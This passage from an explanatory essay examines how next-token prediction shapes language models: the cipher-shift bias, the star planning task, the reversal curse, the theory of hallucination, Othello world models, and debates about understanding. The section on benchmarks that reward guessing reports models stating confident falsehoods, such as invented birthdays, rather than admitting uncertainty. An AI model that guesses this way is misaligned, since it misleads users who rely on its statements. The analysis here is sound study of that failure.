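The choice of shift had an even larger effect. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common on the web, and under 3 per cent with any other shift. Its wrong answers were often famous quotations, including the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech for an unrelated message. Bayes' rule explains this too, because if the model can't tell which message fits the code, its answer depends only on the second factor, the probability of the message itself. The probability of the input usually had little effect, but it had a large one when the task was to give a public figure's birthday,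 which a model can know only from its training text.

The pull towards probable answers comes from the objective, since a text predictor has to learn which sentences are common. McCoy and colleagues expect it in any system that models how text is distributed, even one that doesn't predict one token at a time. The weakness on rare tasks comes from the data, and they would expect it in almost any system that learns from statistics.

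Reasoning training has reduced both effects. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). Its accuracy at decoding still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable messages to 92 per cent for the most probable. It did about as well on rare tasks as on common ones, partly because the tests were too easy for it. On a harder sorting test, in which every word began with "i", it was better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but it wrote far more reasoning for the second letters.

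In *Strategy-Induct* (2026), prompts that spelled out a decoding strategy helped most with the rarer shifts. They also helped weaker reasoning models, such as o3-mini at low effort, which suggests that those models could follow the procedure but didn't reliably use it unprompted. A model that can run code can avoid the problem, because a few lines of code decode every shift equally well. But no such program exists for translating a surprising sentence, where a model could also mistakenly replace "chanted" with "changed".

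### A plan that training never teaches

A common objection to next-token prediction is that errors build up. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that this argument depends on the model having learned to predict each token well and going wrong only while generating. If so, a program that checked the output and went back after a mistake might correct such errors. They were more worried that training might never produce a good predictor.

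They showed this with a path-finding task. Several arms lead outwards from a central point and never meet, forming a star. The model receives all the connections in random order, along with the start and the goal, and has to write out the path between them. Here is a small star with two arms:

7 → 25 → 9 → 31

7 → 3 → 18 → 40

If the goal is 31, the answer is 7, 25, 9, 31. The only difficult step is the one after 7, because both 25 and 3 are connected to it. Working backwards makes that step easy, since only 9 leads to 31, only 25 leads to 9, and 25 comes straight after 7, the start.

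Ordinary training doesn't teach the network to work backwards, because teacher forcing gives it the true path so far at every position. To predict 9, it sees 25 and only has to find the connection that begins with 25. It can then predict 31 from 9 in the same way. The network quickly learns to follow connections forwards, which works for every step except the first. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

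Once the network has learned the shortcut, only the first step can still train it to look ahead. The first step provides little to learn from, because a method that is almost right gets it right no more often than guessing does. Suppose working backwards takes five operations and the network could try ten at each stage. Only one of the 100,000 combinations is correct, and the loss hardly falls as the network gets closer to it.

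The two researchers trained models on 200,000 stars and tested them on new stars of the same shape. The models solved the training examples perfectly but only about 1/d of the new ones, where d is the number of arms. They would have done as well by picking an arm at random. GPT-2 Large, which had already been trained on ordinary text, also failed, as did Mamba, a network without attention. When the researchers started a model on the wrong arm, it nearly always followed that arm to the end. When they trained models to write the path backwards from the goal, even small ones learned the task.

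Predicting several tokens at once can remove the shortcut. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the true path in the network's input with meaningless filler, so the network had to predict every point from the list of connections alone. This worked on some of the easier stars, and in the example they examined, the network learned the points nearest the goal first. But on most stars the network could not fit the training examples. Later results are also mixed. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports success on stars with two arms, but in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), networks with four prediction heads failed on a star with five arms. A network that also learned to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved the same star perfectly. Diffusion models, which don't have to work from left to right, reached near-perfect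 accuracy in *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), though in some training runs they never learned the backwards route.

The cause is therefore the training objective, specifically predicting each token from the true ones before it. The amount of data isn't the cause, since the shortcut would fit any number of examples and the same architectures learn the reversed task easily. The result is consistent with the argument from the best predictor. By the chain rule, a next-token predictor that solves every star must exist, and its loss on new stars would be lower than a guesser's, but training doesn't find it.

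It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary text. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) calls the task a "minimal textbook adversarial example", and most writing gives a network more to learn from than a star does. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories have a similar problem. An author may need to decide on a character's past before writing the conflict that this past later resolves, but a model trained on the finished novel could learn to write each part from the parts before it. They expect that such a model would write arbitrary conflicts and contrived endings, but they didn't test this.

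A model post-trained to reason can avoid the problem by writing the path backwards in its working and then reversing it, so it doesn't have to find the first step in a single pass. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) studies planning that a model does without writing anything down, so it avoids reinforcement learning. Reasoning text doesn't change what ordinary next-token training teaches, but it makes the missing skill less necessary.

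### Facts learned in one direction

A model that has learned from its training text that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer may be unable to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) uses this example to explain the reversal curse, in which a model learns a fact in one direction but not the other. This affects facts stored in the weights. A model can normally answer in either direction if the prompt states who Cruise's mother is.

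Call the son A and the mother B. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" raises p(B | A), the probability of her name after his. The reverse question depends on p(A | B). Bayes' rule links the two:

p(A | B) = p(B | A) × p(A) / p(B)

A person who reads "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" can infer that Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise, but nothing in the training makes the network's probabilities reflect this inference. The loss on that sentence doesn't depend on what the network would predict after "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is", so the network can predict the sentence perfectly without learning to answer the reverse question.

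*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used artificial facts to show that models do understand that "mother of" and "child of" are inverses. The failure comes mainly from word order. When the training text included both orders, the models did almost equally well in both directions. The curse thus comes from both an objective that predicts only from left to right and data that state a fact in only one order, and changing either one helps. *Improving LLMs' Learning for Coreference Resolution* (2025) describes how some developers also train on text with its segments in reverse order. Diffusion models are also less sensitive to order.

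The reversal curse still appears in recent experiments. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with a billion weights on facts like "Alice's husband is Bob". It almost never managed the reverse, that Bob's wife is Alice. Since the model had already been through its first stage of training, this failure also shows that further training on one-directional facts doesn't cure the problem. A different recipe for the training data raised the success rate to 50 per cent. Similarly, a translation model that finished its training on English-to-Indonesian pairs could hardly translate from Indonesian to English.

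It is hard to say how far the leading commercial models still have the problem, because a fair test needs facts that occur in only one order in the training text, and outsiders can't search that text. The Cruise example no longer works as a test because so many people have now written about it in both directions. Users are most likely to meet the problem with obscure facts, though a model that can search the web may be able to look them up.

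### Why a model makes up a birthday

Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and three colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. People usually call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that learning to predict text leads to some hallucinations even if every statement in the training text is true.

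Their proof compares making statements with judging them. Take a set of statements about birthdays, half of them true and half of them random falsehoods. Any language model can act as a judge if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. Then

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements. Birthdays follow no pattern, so for people missing from the training text the judge does no better than a coin toss. Its error rate is 1/2, and the first term is 1. V/E is small, because each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between how often the model's own statements pass the 1/E threshold and how often statements from the training text do. If all three approximations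 hold, nearly everything the model states about these people's birthdays is false.

A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but then it would predict the text badly and δ would be large. Training with cross-entropy loss pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. For example, people who write about birthdays usually give a date, so a model that matches their writing gives one too.

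Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate the minimum share of birthdays a model will get wrong. The share of observations that have occurred exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. So if 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts some small terms, which lower the guaranteed minimum to about 18 per cent for a perfectly calibrated model trained on 100 million examples.

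This argument applies to any system that learns to match the distribution of a body of text, even if it isn't a transformer or doesn't predict one word at a time. The errors it explains come from that broad objective combined with facts that the data barely cover. Other false statements have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because the network receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. A model may also repeat a conspiracy theory because its training text contains it.

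### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to respond "I don't know" instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to do this, because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined worked this way. On such tests, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that responds "I don't know" when it is uncertain.

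They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The table shows the result for a model that is 60 per cent sure.

| Threshold t | Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score if it answers | Score for "I don't know" |
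|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the usual grading) | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0 |

Only the last rule makes it better for this model to admit that it doesn't know.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test that does penalise wrong answers. It has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis runs it. When Artificial Analysis announced *AA-Omniscience* in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know:

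rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, which was still high but well below the 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis then removed questions that had become too easy, so later figures aren't directly comparable. The lowest rates on the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, are 4 per cent, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

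Knowing more doesn't stop a model from guessing. Claude Fable 5.2 answered the most questions correctly, 79 per cent, but its overall score of 67 implies that it got about 12 per cent wrong. Those wrong answers make up more than half of the questions it failed to answer correctly. For LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, that share is 8 per cent, one of the lowest. It would be zero for a model that declined every question.

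Leading models' guessing rates range from 4 per cent to more than half, so the prediction objective does not force a finished model to guess. Base models learn to guess from that objective, but how much a finished model still does so depends on post-training and on what developers reward. Even under the Artificial Analysis score, which deducts one point for a wrong answer, a model that is 60 per cent sure gains on average by answering. Web search helps a model find facts it hasn't learned, but when the search fails, the usual grading still favours a guess.

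## Does doing the task well amount to understanding it?

A chatbot that correctly guesses someone's birthday produces the same sentence as one that learned the date in training. Most people would say that only the second one knows the birthday. Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that even the second one does, because they think a language model learns only which words tend to follow which.

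### Three prompts

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) compares three prompts. A model completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", and "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire".

"Neil Armstrong" is the right answer to who first walked on the Moon because of a historical event. "The Shire" is the right answer to where Frodo lived only within Tolkien's novels. "Little star" barely refers to anything, and it correctly follows "Twinkle, twinkle" only because the words occur in the rhyme. The people asking the questions notice these differences, but a base model produces all three answers in the same way, as likely continuations.

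Shanahan then imagines Alice asking a friend, Bob, and a simple chatbot which country lies south of Rwanda. Both answer Burundi. Bob can look at a map, ask someone else, or change his mind if he is wrong. Shanahan argues that a system has beliefs about the world only if it can respond to evidence from the world in this way, and a language model on its own can't. An encyclopedia also contains the fact about Burundi, but nobody thinks it believes anything. He adds that knowing "Burundi" is a likely next word is not the same as knowing where Burundi is. If it were, knowing that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle twinkle" would be the same as knowing that "twinkle twinkle little", which makes no sense.

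The comparison with the rhyme shows that a model can predict a word without knowing anything about the world, but not that it always does so. A model might give "Burundi" because it has memorised a phrase, or because it has something like an internal map of Africa. Only the map would reliably help it continue "Driving north from Burundi, you enter". Beckmann and Queloz (2025) report in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that researchers have found internal features for latitude and longitude in Llama 2.

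The point about evidence is stronger. If Burundi changed its name tomorrow, Bob would hear about it, but a model with a perfect internal map would keep predicting the old name until someone retrained it or put the news in its prompt.

In the 2024 clarification, Shanahan adds that the word "belief" fits some systems better than others. A person asked whether a particular pot is full of water can walk over and look, but a simple chatbot can't. The word fits better as a system gains the ability to see images, fetch web pages, run code or move a robot. By that standard, an agent that runs a program, sees it fail and corrects its earlier statement is much closer to having beliefs than the chatbots of 2022 were.

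### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), make the stronger claim that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning at all. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and message each other by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and starts with no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

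The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often wrote that after similar messages, though it has no idea what a coconut is. The reply satisfies A only because she supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks, and she asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail here because it can't connect words to things.

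Bender and Koller use "form" for the observable side of language, such as marks or bytes. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can intend to communicate with it. Understanding e means working out i. These intentions concern things outside language, such as a window that someone wants open. Training text contains only e, so they conclude that no amount of it would be enough to learn the pairs.

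But by the argument from the best predictor, the octopus may be able to infer a good deal about i from e. Suppose A and B mention that the camp is 3 kilometres from the spring, the spring is 4 from the beach, and the beach is 5 from the camp. A triangle with those sides must have a right angle at the spring. A and B never mention the angle, but an octopus that worked it out could better predict what they would write about directions. Text can therefore reveal how things are arranged, but the octopus still couldn't tell the map from its mirror image, or pick out the spring if someone showed it the island.

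Text also stores a lot of this information in little space. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, notes that 30 seconds of very low-quality video take up about 2.5 megabytes, while all of *War and Peace* takes up about 3. Writers record mostly the facts that people care about. Rothschild argues that this is why systems that learn to predict language develop general reasoning, and why systems without much language have not.

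Another reply is that meaning lies largely in the relations among concepts. Someone who understands "bachelor" knows that bachelors are unmarried men, and a model can learn this from text. Bender and Koller reject this kind of reply because it leaves out that people use language to communicate about things other than words. Which side seems right may depend on the word. Nobody can point at a promise as they can at a coconut, and much of understanding "Anna promised" is knowing what follows from it, such as that the neighbour may complain if she forgets. Relations among words leave out more of the meaning of "cat" and "grey".

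Bender and Koller also used the octopus argument to make a prediction, which has not held up well. They typed the bear emergency into a GPT-2 demo, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chat models give sensible advice. Strictly speaking, these models aren't counterexamples, because Bender and Koller exempt systems that have learned from labelled reading tests or from text linked to images. They even accept that a system could learn some meaning from program code if the code comes with tests that list inputs and expected outputs, and the system can recognise those tests. Ordinary web text contains a lot of material like this, so it is hard to find a useful model that has learned from form alone.

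Bender and Koller accept that translation systems trained without parallel text would seem to contradict their conclusion if they became as accurate as systems trained with it. They suggest that such a result could instead mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Briakou and colleagues' larger model translated into English almost as well when its training text contained no translations. Anyone who keeps Bender and Koller's definition must therefore accept that a system can translate quite well without understanding either language.

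### A board that nobody showed the model

Researchers can test whether prediction produces an internal model of a situation by choosing a situation simple enough to know completely. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used the board game Othello, in which a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs flips them to their own colour. One move can change many squares, so a list of moves doesn't directly show what is on the board.

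The team trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a sequence of tokens such as "C5", and nothing in the data described the board or the rules. In new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check that it hadn't memorised the games, the team trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

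They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's internal vectors. The best probe had an error rate of about 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent for a similar probe on an untrained network. They also changed the vectors so that the probe's output for one disc switched to the other colour. The network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board, so the network uses this information to choose its moves.

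The successful probes were small neural networks. Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums, were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, so the successful probes may have been doing much of the computation themselves. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes work almost perfectly if they detect "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

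A little algebra shows why this matters. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. A disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. To detect black discs from m and t, a linear probe would need a score

w₁m + w₂t + b

that is positive when m and t are equal and negative when they differ. The two scores that should be positive add up to 2b, and so do the two that should be negative, so no choice of weights works. The network had a clear record of the board, but from the point of view of the player whose turn it was.

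*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) takes results like these as support for the view that language models can learn the structure and rules of a complex system. The results refute the claim that next-token prediction can produce only surface statistics. But Othello has only 64 squares and no hidden information. A network trained on random moves also gets no evidence that players want to win, so whether it understands Othello depends on whether someone can understand a game without knowing its aim.

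### Kepler without Newton

Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be because he found that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other things. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts like Kepler also learns what Newton discovered.

They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect. The team then trained it further to give the gravitational force between each planet and its sun. Newton's law gives this force as

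F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A program then searched for the formula that best fitted the network's answers. On five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A simple method that started from the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

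Missing information about the planets' masses probably doesn't explain why the network failed to learn the force law. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, but Vafa and colleagues gave the network two examples of the force from each test orbit. Since the masses don't change during an orbit, the network only had to learn how the force varies with distance. It also failed when they trained it on pairs of bodies with similar masses. It more likely failed because predicting positions doesn't require forces. Once a network can predict positions from the ellipse, learning the law behind it would improve those predictions very little.

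Vafa and colleagues trained networks to write out the board in Othello. The networks often got some squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. In random games, the next move depends only on which moves are legal, so the networks had learned enough of the board to predict the next move.

These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues. A network can contain a nearly complete record of the board and still not rely on it when learning a new task from a few examples. The record was still of some use for new tasks. When Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to identify which colour had more discs, one that had first learned to predict moves was 95.6 per cent accurate, compared with 75.4 per cent for one that had not.

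They also gave three general-purpose reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, a planet's positions and a few force values, and asked for the remaining values. Most answers were poor. All three models could surely have stated Newton's law, so this resembles Potemkin understanding, in which a model defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it. However, the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, and the test covered only five solar systems.

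Transformers' failure to learn the Newtonian model from prediction may not be permanent. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) traces it to the lack of simple assumptions, for example that nearby points in space should have similar representations and that the next position depends mainly on recent ones. With these built in, transformers could learn the model from the same kind of prediction. Accurate prediction alone therefore doesn't show whether a network has found the underlying law.

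### What "just" leaves out

People who accept the results of all these experiments may still say that a language model is *just* a next-token predictor. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, reply that one could equally say it just crunches numbers, since everything it does is arithmetic. The reason to call it a next-token predictor is that its developers adjusted the arithmetic to predict tokens. On this view, a thing's function is what its makers designed or refined it to do.

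Functions can change, though. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy because children played with it and the manufacturer then added colours and moulds. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers designed it to displace water and seem to have changed the formula little since. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore don't count lubrication as its function. They argue that chat models are like Play-Doh because developers train them further to answer questions and give advice.

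This argument works only for models that have had post-training. A base model used to translate a letter is more like WD-40, which was made to prevent corrosion but is used for many other jobs. The paper's other argument covers base models too. Suppose one model is good at questions about baseball and another at questions about baking. Both predict the next token, so that fact can't explain why the baseball model gives bad advice on whisking eggs. We have to describe what each model has learned about its subject.

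Grzankowski and colleagues compare the view that language models only predict the next token with the view that evolution is only about genes. Genes carry traits from one generation to the next, but biologists also need to study whole organisms to explain which genes spread. The comparison wrongly treats next-token training as a form of reinforcement learning, but the point about explanation doesn't depend on that. In the Othello experiment, saying that the network predicts the next token doesn't explain why its predictions change when researchers flip a disc in its internal representation of the board.

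The training objective still explains some things that a description of the model's knowledge would miss. For example, GPT-4 decoded likely sentences much better than unlikely ones in the same cipher, which we would not expect if we described it only as a code-breaker. "Next-token predictor" is a useful but incomplete description of a base model.

### Three grades of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz avoid a single yes or no by distinguishing three grades of understanding, all of which involve seeing connections.

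Understanding a concept involves connecting the different forms in which the same thing appears. In Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers at Anthropic found a feature that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it. When they fixed the feature's activity at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model wrote that it was the bridge. The feature therefore affects the model's output as well as responding to its input.

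State-of-the-world understanding means connecting concepts into facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco, and keeping track of facts that change. The paper's main example of tracking changing facts is the Othello network.

Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a rule that produces them. Their best example is a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 makes 13 because 126 is 13 more than a full turn. At first the network memorised its examples and failed on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it answered nearly all new sums correctly. It had learned to turn numbers into angles and to combine them with the formula

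cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

A full turn brings an angle back to where it started, so the network doesn't have to subtract 113. To add a and b, it gives each possible answer c a score of

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

which is highest when c is right. With k = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998 instead of 1, which is too close to be reliable. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of k. With k = 20, for example, the same wrong answer would score only 0.44.

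The network found a rule that nobody had given it, but only when training also penalised large weights, which favours simple solutions over memorised tables. As with the planets, whether a network learns a principle depends on more than how well it predicts its training examples.

Large language models seldom rely on a single mechanism. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the total roughly and calculates its final digits separately, then combines the results. Beckmann and Queloz call such combinations a "motley mix", in which good methods and crude shortcuts run in parallel and a shortcut sometimes determines the output. For example, researchers found a circuit that correctly follows an argument's logical form, but other mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can override that circuit. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions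 than a valid argument that apples are fruits.

The mixture can sometimes be separated. In an experiment that Beckmann and Queloz describe, Merullo and colleagues removed parts of a model that matter only for particular inputs. The model became worse at reciting text and answering questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason and to answer questions from a passage in the prompt. Reading a passage and remembering a fact may therefore rely on rather different parts of a model, even when they produce the same answer.

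Beckmann and Queloz argue that people differ from models because they can override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain a great deal. This describes good scientists better than it describes most people most of the time. Someone adding 36 and 59 in a shop may also combine an estimate of the total with its last digit, and Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people use many shortcuts. They don't measure how often people and models each rely on a principle, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But they are right to warn that a long run of correct answers doesn't show whether a principle or a collection of shortcuts produced them, and the two may give different answers in an unusual case.

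### What evidence can decide

Some of this debate is about facts, and experiments show that a next-token predictor can learn more than surface statistics and that it can predict very well without having found the underlying law. Other disagreements would remain even if everyone knew exactly how a model worked, because people differ on what understanding requires. The table applies four such requirements to two kinds of system, and its entries are rough judgements.

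| What "understanding" requires | A network trained only on text | An agent that can also see, search and act |
|---|---|---|
| An internal model of the situation that affects the answers | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| A link between words and things outside text | Only indirect | Partly |
| The ability to check a statement and correct it | No | Often |
| A general principle instead of shortcuts | Sometimes | Sometimes |

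Evidence can change the table's entries, but it can't settle which row to use. Bender and Koller's definition corresponds to the second row and Shanahan's account of belief to the third. On both rows, the agent does better than the network their arguments were mainly about. Someone who has to rely on a model in unfamiliar cases has more reason to care about the last row, where seeing and searching may not help much. For a verdict on Anna, some philosophers would add a requirement to the table, such as the capacity to disapprove.
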